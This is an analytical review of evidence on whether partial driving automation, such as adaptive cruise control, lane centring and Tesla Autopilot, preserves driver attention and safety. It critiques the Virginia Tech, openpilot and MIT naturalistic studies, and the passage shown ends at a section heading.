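# Evidence that partial automation can preserve attention and improve safety

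## Two ways for people and automation to share a task

In partial automation, a machine performs part of a task and a person performs or oversees the rest. This is common in transport. An autopilot holds an airliner's altitude while the crew deals with the radio and the weather. Cruise control holds a car's speed while the driver steers. Train protection equipment applies the brakes if a driver runs past a stop signal. A common worry is that partial automation is worse than either manual control or full automation, because the machine does enough of the work to let the person's attention drift but too little to manage alone.

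That worry combines an old, well-argued theory about people with a prediction about crashes. The prediction needs evidence from actual vehicles, and that evidence is more mixed than the theory would suggest.

### Why a reliable machine may need a better operator

The classic statement of the theory is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about control rooms in industrial plants, with a few examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These are mostly watching the automatic system for faults and taking over when one occurs.

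People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge relied on the vigilance experiments of the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a blank clock face with a single second hand that occasionally jumped two seconds instead of one. The longer they watched, the more jumps they missed. (In *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), a talk published by the Toyota Research Institute, its then head Gill Pratt tried 20 seconds of this on a press audience and guessed that half the room had caught a jump.) Bainbridge concluded that nobody, however motivated, can attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Detecting rare faults is therefore a job for an alarm, but someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write numbers down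 without taking them in.

Taking over is harder still. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who once made a few smooth adjustments now overshoots and has to correct his own corrections. He also lacks a feel for what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators about to take manual control would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. He also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual even though he has had less practice. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which almost never need a human, may need the greatest investment in training the human.

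*Flight-Deck Automation*, a 1980 NASA paper by Wiener and Curry, describes a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic when its autopilot disengaged so gently that the aircraft was in a steep descending spiral before the crew acted. It lost 30,000 feet before they recovered it. Pratt made the similar point that the less often a car's automated system hands control back, the more the driver may come to over-trust it.

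These predictions are based on how people work, and they might not hold in some situations. Watching Mackworth's clock is very dull, whereas a motorway has traffic on it. Pratt himself thought that mild secondary tasks, such as chatting on a two-way radio, might help long-haul truck drivers stay alert, though he noted that experts disagree. Bainbridge cited work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. So the benefits of automation can outweigh its drawbacks, at least when people are busy.

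"Partial" automation can also mean either automation that is only somewhat reliable or automation that performs only some of the task. Wiener and Curry suggested that operators of a very unreliable device will expect trouble and be good at handling it, and that operators of a very reliable one will seldom need to. They thought an intermediate level of reliability might be "quite insidious", because the device looks dependable and then fails when the operator has stopped expecting it to. They offered this as a plausible guess, not a finding, and it concerns only reliability. An emergency braking system does almost none of the driving and an autopilot does nearly all of the flying in cruise, but either could be reliable or unreliable. A problem with intermediate reliability is therefore not by itself a reason to avoid automating part of a task.

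### One car on one motorway

The driving systems are easy to confuse, so this example follows a single car. A driver joins a motorway at 65 miles per hour in a recent model with the usual equipment. She steers and works the pedals herself while two systems run in the background, and on most trips she will not notice either.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. Lane keeping assistance briefly corrects the steering when the car drifts out of its lane. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body in the United States, calls this lane departure prevention. If a driver reaches for her sunglasses and the car drifts towards the white line, the system steers it back and then stops steering. She still does the rest of the driving, including steering through the next bend.

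A few miles on, she switches on adaptive cruise control (ACC) and chooses a speed and a following gap. While the road is clear, the car holds that speed. When it comes up behind a slower van, it slows down and then adjusts its speed to keep the chosen gap. She doesn't have to work the pedals, but she still steers, and she has to be ready to brake or accelerate if the system handles something badly.

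Then she turns on lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. With both ACC and lane centring on, she has partial driving automation, a system that continuously steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and take over when needed. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist are examples. Her remaining job looks much like the one Bainbridge described.

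Now the van changes lanes and uncovers a stopped car. The system may slow down for it, or its sensors may fail to detect it. By Pratt's figures, a car at this speed covers around 100 feet every second, and a driver supervising such a system may get only a second or two of warning. If she doesn't brake in time, AEB may stop her car or may only slow it before the impact. Afterwards, she immediately regains control.

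SAE International, the engineering body whose standard most of the industry uses, classifies these systems by what they do on a *sustained* basis. At Level 0 the driver does all of the sustained driving. At Level 1 a system handles either steering or speed, so ACC or lane centring alone is Level 1. At Level 2 a system handles both at the same time. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the level on the features running at a given moment, so the car in the example went from Level 0 to Level 2 in a few miles without any change of equipment. AEB and lane keeping assistance don't count towards a level because they act only momentarily. The simplified SAE chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public education handout, lists AEB under Level 0, which is nearly the same classification.

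At all of these levels the person is driving, even when her feet are off the pedals and she isn't steering. SAE is explicit that this is the role the design expects of her, so a driver who stops watching the road under ACC is still the driver, though she is neglecting that role. "Level 2" therefore identifies who is responsible for driving without indicating whether that person is paying attention.

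Brand names add to the confusion. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) collected the names that educational materials and manufacturers' manuals use for each system type. These sources used "Lane Tracing Assist" for lane departure warning, lane keeping assistance, lane centring, and lane centring combined with ACC. When a study reports a finding about "lane assist", readers have to check which of these systems the cars had.

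### Who backs up whom

Lane keeping assistance and lane centring both steer the car, and may well use the same camera, but they give the driver different roles. Lane keeping assistance is an example of protective automation, which intervenes only when the person doing the task makes a mistake. In supervised automation, such as lane centring, the system does the task while a person watches and intervenes when it makes a mistake.

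Wiener and Curry made an early version of this distinction. They wrote that automating a *control* task means the operator monitors the computer, while automating a *monitoring* task means the computer monitors the operator. They treated these as separate dimensions, so a cockpit could have a lot of one and little of the other. Toyota later named the two arrangements Guardian, which engages only when needed, and Chauffeur, which drives all the time. Pratt counted anti-lock brakes and AEB as early forms of Guardian, and said Guardian and Chauffeur used basically the same perception and planning software. If so, the hazard Bainbridge described comes less from the technology than from the job it leaves to the human.

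The trouble with supervision, as Bainbridge put it, is that it gives the operator a task that is only possible for someone who is already in control. Under protective automation, the person is already in control. They stay in practice and know what the traffic has been doing, while a machine that doesn't get bored watches for rare events. Bainbridge had a short section on machines that counteract human error, from simple interlocks to elaborate computation, and her case against leaving people to monitor doesn't apply to them. Sharing the task this way could also catch more hazards. MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments* quotes a calculation that a driver and a system that each catch 99 percent of hazards would together catch 99.99 percent. This holds only if they don't tend to miss the same ones.

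Protective automation can warn or brake when there is no danger, and people learn to ignore alarms that have been false before. They can also come to rely on it too much. Wiener and Curry asked when operators start to treat a warning system as the primary device instead of the backup. A driver who looks at her phone because the car will brake for her is treating automatic braking this way, even though it was designed as a backup.

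Adaptive cruise control (ACC) on its own does not fit neatly into either category. The driver supervises the automated speed control but still steers, and it is hard to steer for long without looking at the road. ACC alone might therefore reduce drivers' attention less than ACC and lane centring together. This is a guess, but researchers can test it with recordings of drivers.

A car can use both arrangements at once. In the stopped-car scene, the driver was the backup for ACC and lane centring, and AEB was the backup for the driver. However, some of these layers may be missing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes, has recommended that Ford modify BlueCruise to require AEB to be engaged. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the board also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines to all manufacturers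 on the same point. When a car with partial driving automation has a good crash record, the reason may be the automation that the driver supervises, the automation that protects the driver, or both.

### What a study can measure

Arguments about partial automation often treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ: whether people look away more, whether they still respond in time, and whether fewer people get hurt. A driver using ACC might look at the scenery more but still respond in time, because she looks back whenever the traffic thickens. She might also keep her eyes on the road and still fail to act. In the test-track experiments of *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), which involved 106 drivers, reminders kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers hit a stationary car or a garbage bag while looking at it, apparently because they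 expected their own car to avoid it. Even when drivers do pay less attention, injuries need not increase if the system prevents more crashes than the inattention causes.

Naturalistic driving studies use cameras and vehicle sensors to record ordinary drivers on ordinary trips. Analysts can then compare the same person's glances with automation on and off, and see how the driver responds when something happens ahead. The main weakness of these studies is that crashes are rare. A study with a few hundred drivers may record hardly any, so analysts use substitutes such as long glances, hard braking and near misses, and it is uncertain how closely these track injuries.

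Studying injuries requires larger datasets, which police and insurers have. An equipped/unequipped comparison compares the crashes of vehicles that have a system with those of vehicles that lack it, whether or not the system was switched on. The result is usually a rate ratio, the equipped group's crash rate divided by the unequipped group's, so 0.8 means a 20 percent lower crash rate. Police files often lack mileage, so some studies use quasi-induced exposure, a method that estimates how much each group drives by counting crashes the system cannot influence.

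The main weakness here is dilution. If a system multiplies the crash rate by *r* while it is on, and it is on for a share *u* of the driving (weighted by how risky that driving is), the comparison will show

$$R = 1 - u(1 - r).$$

This hardly matters for AEB. In *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for IIHS, Mueller reports that observers found AEB active in 93 percent of equipped cars arriving at dealerships in 2023. With that as a rough value of *u*, a system that halves the relevant crashes would show a ratio of about 0.54, close to the true 0.5. But if partial driving automation were on for a tenth of the driving, a system that halved crashes while it was on would show a ratio of 0.95, and one that raised them by half would show 1.05. Random variation could easily hide either effect. The possible benefit is also limited. Mueller cites an IIHS estimate that if automation drove every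 mile on US interstates and never crashed, total crash deaths would fall by 17 percent and crash injuries by 9 percent. So when a comparison of equipped and unequipped cars finds no effect of partial driving automation, the result is equally weak evidence against a benefit and against a harm.

An in-use comparison, which compares crashes while a system was on with crashes while it was off, removes the dilution. But it introduces a worse problem, because drivers do not switch these systems on at random. As Mueller points out, ACC and lane centring typically work only on faster roads, where crashes are relatively infrequent. If motorways had half the crash rate of other roads, a system that had no effect but was used only on motorways would appear to halve crashes compared with driving everywhere else. Good studies compare similar roads, but even on one stretch of motorway, drivers may take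 over when it rains or the traffic gets difficult.

An in-use comparison also requires knowing whether the system was on when the crash happened, which is often unknown. US regulators require manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but the NTSB found through two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that Ford had no way to learn of such crashes in its own cars. The board has since asked for a rule requiring new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer after a reportable crash and record whether the system was on.

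## Virginia Tech's recordings of drivers with adaptive cruise and lane keeping

Crash data can leave it unclear whether a system was on, but a camera aimed at the instrument panel shows this. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute has recorded two groups of drivers this way, one in borrowed cars and one in their own. The groups behaved differently, and people cite the work to support opposite conclusions about distraction.

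### 120 drivers in borrowed cars

*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) reports on 120 drivers around Washington, DC, who each borrowed a car for four weeks. The study was done for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The ten cars were two each of the Audi Q7, Infiniti Q50, Mercedes E350, Tesla Model S and Volvo XC90, and all could control speed and help with steering at the same time. The drivers were aged 25 to 54, half were women, and all drove at least 60 miles per weekday. Fewer than a third had driven a car with similar speed control before, so a researcher demonstrated the systems and then rode along while each driver tried them. The drivers' pay depended on their mileage and on filling in questionnaires, but not on using the automation.

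The drivers covered 216,585 miles, about 163,000 of them at 40 mph or more. At those speeds, both systems were on for 70,384 miles (43 percent), one was on for 50,454, and neither was on for about 42,400. Drivers used the systems more on interstates and less in rain or heavy traffic, as the manufacturers intend, so the automated miles were easier ones. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, a later Virginia Tech study of 47 cars, found a similar preference for motorways. On trips where drivers used the systems, they were on for about 32 percent of the time.

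There was too much video to review by eye, so the team randomly sampled 15-second clips of driving above 40 mph with visible lane markings, taking up to a dozen per driver in each condition. The sample had 1,295 clips with both systems on, 1,083 with one on and 1,052 with neither. Trained staff then coded what the drivers were doing and where they were looking.

Drivers were doing something besides driving in 60 percent of the clips with both systems on, 62 percent with one on and 66 percent with neither. Distraction was, if anything, lower with automation, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051) after adjusting for road, weather, traffic, driver and car. The percentages are high partly because they include talking to a passenger, which was the most common activity. The next most common was adjusting or watching the instrument panel,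 which someone supervising the automation should do occasionally.

When drivers were busy with another task, their eyes were off the road 13.2 percent of the time with both systems on and 11.7 percent with neither, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.11). At the end of the four weeks, drivers tended to agree that the steering system worked well enough for them to do something else while it was on. But they did not do other things more often when it was on.

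Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention should matter most on long trips. Russell and colleagues therefore recruited another 48 people for a single four-hour trip in a Tesla Model S, and got results similar to the main study's.

### Requests to take over, and near-crashes

The cars sometimes displayed and sounded a request for the driver to take over the steering. Russell and colleagues examined 449 of these requests. In 331 of them, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, and many drivers complained that the requests were confusing or annoying. Drivers reacted to 95 of the other 118 requests within five seconds, taking 0.94 seconds on average, and had a hand back on the wheel within five seconds in 83 cases.

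In the remaining 35 cases, no hand returned in time. Russell and colleagues think drivers were deliberately testing how long the car would steer itself, often while explaining it to a passenger. In the six cases they examined individually, the drivers were looking ahead in clear weather and traffic was moving freely or steadily, which fits this explanation but can't rule out inattention in the other 29. The requests are also weak evidence of how drivers respond to danger, because most of the cars issued them after failing to detect hands on the wheel, and none came during a crash or near-crash.

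There were 71 crashes and near-crashes in all, of which 40 happened below 40 mph with nothing switched on. The remaining 31 give these rates:

| Systems on | Crashes and near-crashes | Miles | Rate per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 13 | 70,340 | 0.18 |
| One | 11 | 50,454 | 0.22 |
| Neither, above 40 mph | 7 | 42,431 | 0.16 |

In the only crash among the 31, a driver tried to enter a buses-only entrance and hit the gate at low speed, having already overridden the automation by braking. Russell and colleagues found no significant difference between the rates, but they were comparing only 13 events with 7. By a rough calculation that treats the events as independent, the true rate with both systems on could be anywhere from less than half the manual rate to almost three times it. The study is therefore good evidence that new users didn't become much more distracted, but it recorded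 too few events to be good evidence about safety.

### Thirty owners in their own cars

*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019), a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, covers the same borrowers and 30 people who drove their own cars for about a year. The owners were familiar with their systems and said they trusted them. Dunn and colleagues sampled the owners' driving more carefully. They matched each 10-second clip recorded with a system on to a clip of the same driver at a similar speed and time of day, when that system was available but off. They had 200 such pairs for both systems together.

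The owners were more distracted with both systems on. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), their odds of doing any secondary task were 1.5 times those in manual driving, and their odds of doing a task that used the eyes or hands were 1.8 times. They also looked away more often and for longer. The borrowers, by contrast, were more likely to do other things and look away when they were driving manually.

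The 1.8 figure is a ratio of odds, so AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Distracted Driving Increases with ADAS Technology* was wrong to report it as "nearly twice as likely". If drivers were doing such tasks in 40 percent of manual clips, for instance, multiplying the odds by 1.8 would raise that to about 55 percent, which is still a substantial increase.

Dunn and colleagues also report that owners doing another task while both systems were on had their eyes off the forward road almost 30 percent of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the borrowers' 13.2 percent, because Dunn and colleagues counted looks in the mirrors as off the road and Russell and colleagues did not.

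Others who cite the report often miss the contrast between owners and borrowers. A summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) attributes the extra distraction to "ADAS" and the lack of it to "L2 systems", apparently mistaking two groups of drivers for two kinds of technology. *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (Lennox, Scully and colleagues, 2024), a review by staff at the consultancy Exponent, cites both Dunn and Russell for the finding that drivers did not do more secondary tasks with automation on. That is true of the borrowers, but they are the same 120 people in both reports, so this is only one result. The review omits the owners' distraction, though it cites the same owners for speeding less.

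Speeding also changed in opposite directions in the two groups. With both systems on, it fell from 17.5 to 11 percent of the owners' clips but rose from 16 to 19 percent of the borrowers'.

The borrowers also looked drowsier with both systems on. Dunn and colleagues counted a driver as drowsy if her eyes were closed for more than 12 percent of a minute of video. By this measure, borrowers were drowsy in 5.4 percent of the sampled clips with both systems on and 3.4 percent with neither. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but the team checked only 919 clips across all three conditions, so the difference may amount to fewer than ten clips. Borrowers also used the systems more on long trips, when they were more likely to be tired anyway. The owners showed signs of drowsiness on only four trips.

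The two reports disagree about the borrowers' safety. Dunn and colleagues found a significantly higher rate of crashes and near-crashes with the systems on, while Russell and colleagues found no difference. Both teams counted 24 events with at least one system on, presumably the same ones. Russell and colleagues compared them with 7 events in manual driving above 40 mph and calculated rates per mile. Dunn and colleagues compared them with 30 events in which the systems were available but off, and calculated rates per minute. Most of the additional events probably happened at lower speeds, and slow driving looks safer when the rate is per minute because each mile takes longer. That may explain much of the disagreement. A result that depends this heavily on the choice of comparison is weak evidence either way. For the owners, Dunn and colleagues found no significant difference.

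### Is it familiarity?

Dunn and colleagues suggest that drivers start in a novelty phase, when they watch the system closely because they don't yet trust it. Later they adapt to it and may begin to rely on it too much. On this account, the borrowers were still in the novelty phase after four weeks, while the owners had left it.

This is plausible, but the groups differed in other ways too. The owners had chosen a car with these features, perhaps because they wanted to do other things while driving. Most were men (22 of 30), some were older than any of the borrowers, and the researchers had not trained them.

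The owners and borrowers also drove different cars. Twelve of the 30 owners drove Teslas, compared with a fifth of the borrowers. Several of the other owners' cars had only lane keeping assistance, which leaves the steering to the driver. Dunn and colleagues counted either this or lane centring, when combined with ACC, as "Level 2", though they acknowledged that lane keeping assistance with ACC doesn't meet SAE's definition. The borrowed cars also had a mixture of systems. Borrowers complained that the steering didn't keep them in the middle of the lane, and Russell and colleagues explained that most of the systems could not. Drivers who still have to steer have a strong reason to watch the road, so the borrowers' good behaviour is weaker evidence about lane centring than the title of the NHTSA report suggests.

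Even among the owners, it isn't clear that automation caused the distraction. Matching clips by driver, speed and time of day rules out many other explanations, but a driver who wants to answer a message may switch the systems on first. She might have answered it anyway, in which case the automation only changed when she did it. How well she supervised the systems while typing would still matter.

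Testing the effect of familiarity means following the same people from their first week onwards. Russell and colleagues looked for a change over their four weeks and found none (p = 0.71), which could mean that familiarity has little effect or that it takes longer than a month. Lennox and colleagues describe a smaller study by Reagan and colleagues (2021), in which people new to Volvo's Pilot Assist did more visual and manual tasks while using it as the four weeks went on. But that study had only ten participants, and some dropped out of the later analysis because they used the system less over time, so the remaining drivers may have been the ones who trusted it most.

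Carey's *Trust but Verify* reports later AAA Foundation research in which drivers' attention tended to drop after weeks of use. The same drivers used the systems more when highway driving was less demanding. Familiarity probably makes drivers look away more, though whether that is dangerous depends on when they do it. A month with a borrowed car is also too short to show how people will drive a car they own.

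### 89 percent compared with what?

A 2018 case study of Tesla Autopilot by Shutko and colleagues had a more reassuring result. According to Lennox and colleagues, its drivers kept their eyes on the road 89 percent of the time with the system on. Shutko and colleagues considered this consistent with manual driving, based on earlier work by Tijerina and others. That work was done before smartphones and may have involved different roads, so the comparison could be wrong in either direction. It would be better to compare the same drivers with the system on and off, as MIT's recordings of Autopilot drivers allow. Shutko and colleagues made that sort of comparison for secondary tasks, and found that people did them about as often with the system on as off.

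### What drivers do when they take over

Glances measure whether drivers could notice a hazard, and *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studied what happened when they acted on one. The data came from cars fitted with openpilot, open-source driver assistance software that can either control the car or record while the manufacturer's system controls it. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, about two-thirds of them from manufacturers' systems. After removing turns, lane changes and stops at lights, they had 6,206 takeovers in which the driver continued along the road.

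In 65.6 percent of takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers started to act before the system switched off. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the median lead was only 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake is one of the usual ways to switch the system off. The figure does show that drivers start many takeovers themselves rather than waiting for the system to switch off.

Time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, is a more informative measure. Wang and Zhou had data on 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5 percent of them, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after takeover than in the five seconds before. Across takeovers with braking, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

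Some of this is unavoidable. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, time to collision starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than

$$\frac{c^2}{s}.$$

A driver 40 metres behind a van and closing at 10 metres per second is four seconds from hitting it, and that time keeps falling until she decelerates at more than 2.5 metres per second squared relative to the van. It would often fall even for a driver who braked in good time. Wang and Zhou had no matching sample of manual driving, so their result can't show whether these drivers reacted later than they would have without automation.

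The researchers tested whether drivers step in when the automation brakes too little. They modelled how hard people braked after taking over, then estimated how quickly the car would have been closing on the vehicle ahead if a person with those habits had been driving for the previous second. Takeovers were more likely when the real car was closing faster than the modelled one. With the closing rate measured as closing speed divided by the gap, each additional 0.01 per second was associated with about 20 percent higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second. Including this measure only slightly improved the prediction of when a takeover would happen, but the pattern is what one would expect from drivers who were supervising.

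In some cases, drivers apparently noticed something the car had missed. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers that looked dangerous, and in 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was visible on video, but the car's recorded signals omitted it, showed it late, or didn't match the video. Wang and Zhou could not tell which component was at fault.

These drivers took over, often with little time to spare. In 40 percent of the rapid-closing cases, time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. The clips include video of the road but not of the driver, so they don't show whether the driver had been watching all along or had just looked up. Every clip is built around a takeover, so the data would not include a driver who never reacted.

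## MIT's recordings of Tesla Autopilot drivers

Drivers who never react are also missing from the study that people cite most often as evidence that partial automation preserves attention. For that study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded people using Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation. They examined thousands of moments when Autopilot disengaged and judged that the driver had coped with every challenging one.

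Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted the paper on Twitter. He had already cited the company's crash figures as evidence that Autopilot was safe. Critics soon objected to the finding, which the Autonocast podcast episode *Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study* described as contrary to all existing research on people and automation. This was overstated, because the borrowers in Virginia Tech's study had not become much more distracted either. The more serious objections concern how the MIT team reached its result.

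### How the researchers judged the drivers

The team began recording soon after Tesla released Autopilot. Cameras filmed the driver's face and body and the road ahead, and the researchers logged data from the car. *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives the total distance as 323,384 miles. Autopilot was on for 34.8 percent of that, or about 112,500 miles.

Fridman and colleagues measured what they called functional vigilance, a supervisor's ability to notice and respond to hazards in time, rather than where the supervisor looks. Their full definition, quoted in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*, also includes the driver's ability to choose when and where to let the automation drive. A driver who switches Autopilot off before a junction it handles poorly is therefore functionally vigilant, even if she was daydreaming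 on the straight road leading up to it.

The researchers reviewed the recording around each of 18,928 disengagements and marked whether it contained a "tricky situation", their term for a challenging scenario that could in theory have led to a crash. Several annotators then compared the timing of the driver's response with that of the critical signal, the cue that called for action, until they agreed on whether the response was timely. This method is reasonable, but it hides how often the annotators disagreed at first.

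According to Rei, drivers anticipated 90.6 percent of the tricky situations, acting before the problem developed. They responded in time to another 4.5 percent, and the remaining 4.9 percent were classified as "other". No driver responded slowly or missed the signal.

Rei gives the number of tricky situations as 8,682, but the paper's abstract gives 8,729, which is the better figure because the abstract is the researchers' own account. The difference would matter only if drivers reacted badly in the 47 extra situations, but according to the abstract, drivers were functionally vigilant in every case. That must include the "other" cases, of which there were about 425 on Rei's total, slightly more than the 390 or so in which a driver responded to something already happening.

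So the result depends mostly on anticipation, which is hard to score. When a driver takes over before anything has gone wrong, the annotator has to imagine what Autopilot would have done. For example, a Slashdot commenter who claimed to be a participant had learned that Autopilot handled the crest of a hill poorly, and said this explained many of the disengagements. Taking over before a crest is sensible and shows that the driver remembers the car's weaknesses, but she might still miss a stopped car on a flat road.

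Another commenter asked for confidence intervals around the zero. If the true chance of a late or missed response is *p* and the *n* cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

or about 1 in 2,900 for 8,729 cases. That would be a very low rate. However, the cases are not independent, because the same drivers contributed many of them. More importantly, the calculation applies only to the kinds of hazard that could get into the sample.

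### Hazards that leave no trace

MIT's annotators examined disengagements, so they could have missed lapses in attention that ended without one. In 2016, Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a truck that was turning across the road. If the truck had cleared the road a few seconds sooner, the same lapse would have led to no crash and, unless Brown had taken over for some other reason, no disengagement.

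A sample of disengagements will include a hazard that the driver doesn't notice only if the car crashes, Autopilot hands back control, or the driver happens to switch it off just then for another reason, such as leaving the motorway. Otherwise, Autopilot deals with the hazard or the other vehicle moves away, and no one examines the recording.

Say that drivers fail to notice a share *m* of hazards, that every hazard they do notice ends in a disengagement, and that a missed one does so with probability *e*. The share of misses in the sample will then be

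$$\frac{me}{1 - m + me}.$$

If *e* is zero, this is zero whatever *m* is. Drivers who missed 1,000 of 10,000 hazards would get a perfect score for the other 9,000. In practice, *e* is probably above zero, since cars do sometimes hand back control, but it could easily be small. MIT's result of zero could therefore come from drivers who noticed nearly everything or from drivers who missed a fair amount and were lucky.

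The study does provide some evidence about late responses. A driver who looked up at the last moment and grabbed the wheel would have produced a disengagement, which the annotators were looking for. Cases in which Autopilot disengaged on its own would also have tested drivers at moments they hadn't chosen. If MIT's drivers had been badly inattentive, some late takeovers should have turned up. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, covers disengagements by both the driver and the system.

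However, the annotators judged subjectively whether a response was late, and none of the events ended in a crash, which makes almost any response look timely. A physical measure such as Wang and Zhou's time to collision can show when a driver narrowly avoided a crash, so using one would have made this part of the result more convincing.

The lack of crashes in 112,500 miles adds little evidence of safety. If people using Autopilot crashed once every 100,000 miles on average, there would still be about a one in three chance of recording no crashes over that distance.

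The study also had no equivalent score for manual driving. Fridman and colleagues concluded that drivers did not over-trust Autopilot enough to cause "significant functional vigilance degradation", but they scored drivers only around Autopilot disengagements. Drivers appeared to supervise Autopilot well, but showing that their vigilance had not degraded would require a comparison with manual driving.

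### Volunteers, old software and no peer review

Edward Niedermeyer, in his critique in The Drive, focused on who took part. In the wider MIT project, some people borrowed MIT's cars for a short time, after checks of their criminal and driving records and more training than a buyer would normally get. Others drove their own Teslas, and the researchers recruited them through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth. Niedermeyer argued that Tesla enthusiasts, some of whom own shares in the company, would drive carefully for a study that might vindicate Autopilot.

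Drivers might act more attentive because they are being filmed, but that is hard to keep up for months. One volunteer, recruited through a flyer at a Tesla service centre, had cameras installed in September 2016 and claimed on Slashdot to remember them perhaps 1 percent of the time. Enthusiasm for the system could also make drivers less attentive, since people who admire it may trust it too much. A more likely problem is that volunteers who agree to months of filming are more careful than average, and the study cannot correct for this.

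Fridman and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. Their drivers were "tech savvy" and did not include high-risk groups such as teenagers. The researchers cautioned that problems might develop over longer periods than they had studied, and that both the annotation and the link between functional vigilance and actual safety were uncertain. The project's web page states only that drivers "in this dataset" "appear to maintain a relatively high degree" of functional vigilance. A forum post quotes that page but omits all of those qualifications from its title, *MIT study shows humans remain vigilant on Autopilot*.

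The cars also had early versions of Autopilot. According to Rei, fewer than a quarter had even the second generation of Autopilot hardware, and most of the miles were driven on software that was already old in 2019. The result is therefore about how people supervised a system that made frequent mistakes.

The team put the paper on its own website, and Niedermeyer criticised Fridman for not seeking peer review. Reviewers would probably have raised the selection problem. Niedermeyer also accused Fridman of favouring Tesla, but disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that this had affected his view. In the *Elon Musk* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, recorded after the paper came out, Fridman said that Tesla had never funded his research and that he had never owned its stock. These disputes don't affect the limits of a sample of disengagements.

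### Why these drivers may have stayed alert

If the drivers did supervise well, the paper, as Rei summarizes it, gives two plausible reasons. They learned Autopilot's limits by using it, and tricky situations were common enough to stop them trusting it too much.

The numbers support the second reason. If the 18,928 disengagements came from all of the Autopilot miles, there was one about every 6 miles and a tricky situation about every 13 miles, or every 12 minutes at 65 miles per hour. These drivers had more to respond to than people doing the kind of monitoring to which Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies. They also regularly practiced taking over, which Bainbridge's operators did not.

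This explanation implies that drivers could supervise a better system less well. With a tenth as many tricky situations, a driver at the same speed would go about two hours between them. Fridman and colleagues recognised this, and it resembles Wiener and Curry's guess about intermediate reliability. It also bears on whether partial automation is dangerous in itself. If a driver's alertness depends on how often the system fails, two systems that do the same share of the driving could have very different effects.

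However, a driver can only learn this way from failures that are frequent and mild. If Autopilot follows the wrong painted line towards an exit, she corrects the steering and knows to watch for it next time. She can't learn this way about a failure to detect a truck that happens once in many thousands of miles. The commenter's list of things to watch for (hill crests, stopped cars, construction zones and exits) is somewhat reassuring, but it includes only known weaknesses.

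Tesla's decision to let people use Autopilot on almost any road with clear lane markings is controversial. Fridman told Musk that this freedom helps drivers explore the system's limits, at least early on, but has the disadvantage that people can use the system basically anywhere. After Brown's crash, the NTSB identified the lack of firm limits on where Autopilot would work as a contributing factor. Niedermeyer objected that the MIT paper presents this feature as a source of vigilance. Both the paper and Niedermeyer could be right, because the freedom to experiment may make most drivers better supervisors while exposing some of them to a hazard the car can't handle.

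It is also unclear how long the learning lasts. Musk said that the driver in a serious Autopilot crash is almost always an experienced user who has become complacent. He gave no figures, and experienced users would be in most of the crashes anyway if they do most of the driving. But in a 2025 study, people new to Autopilot looked away more as the weeks passed, even though they became quicker to answer the car's attention reminders.

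Fridman asked Musk whether the result would hold across the broader population, since the drivers he studied were a small subset and a minority of other people might become less vigilant. Musk replied that the question would soon be moot because the system would become so good that human intervention would make it less safe. This prediction about the technology leaves open whether other drivers would stay vigilant.

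### Where Autopilot drivers look

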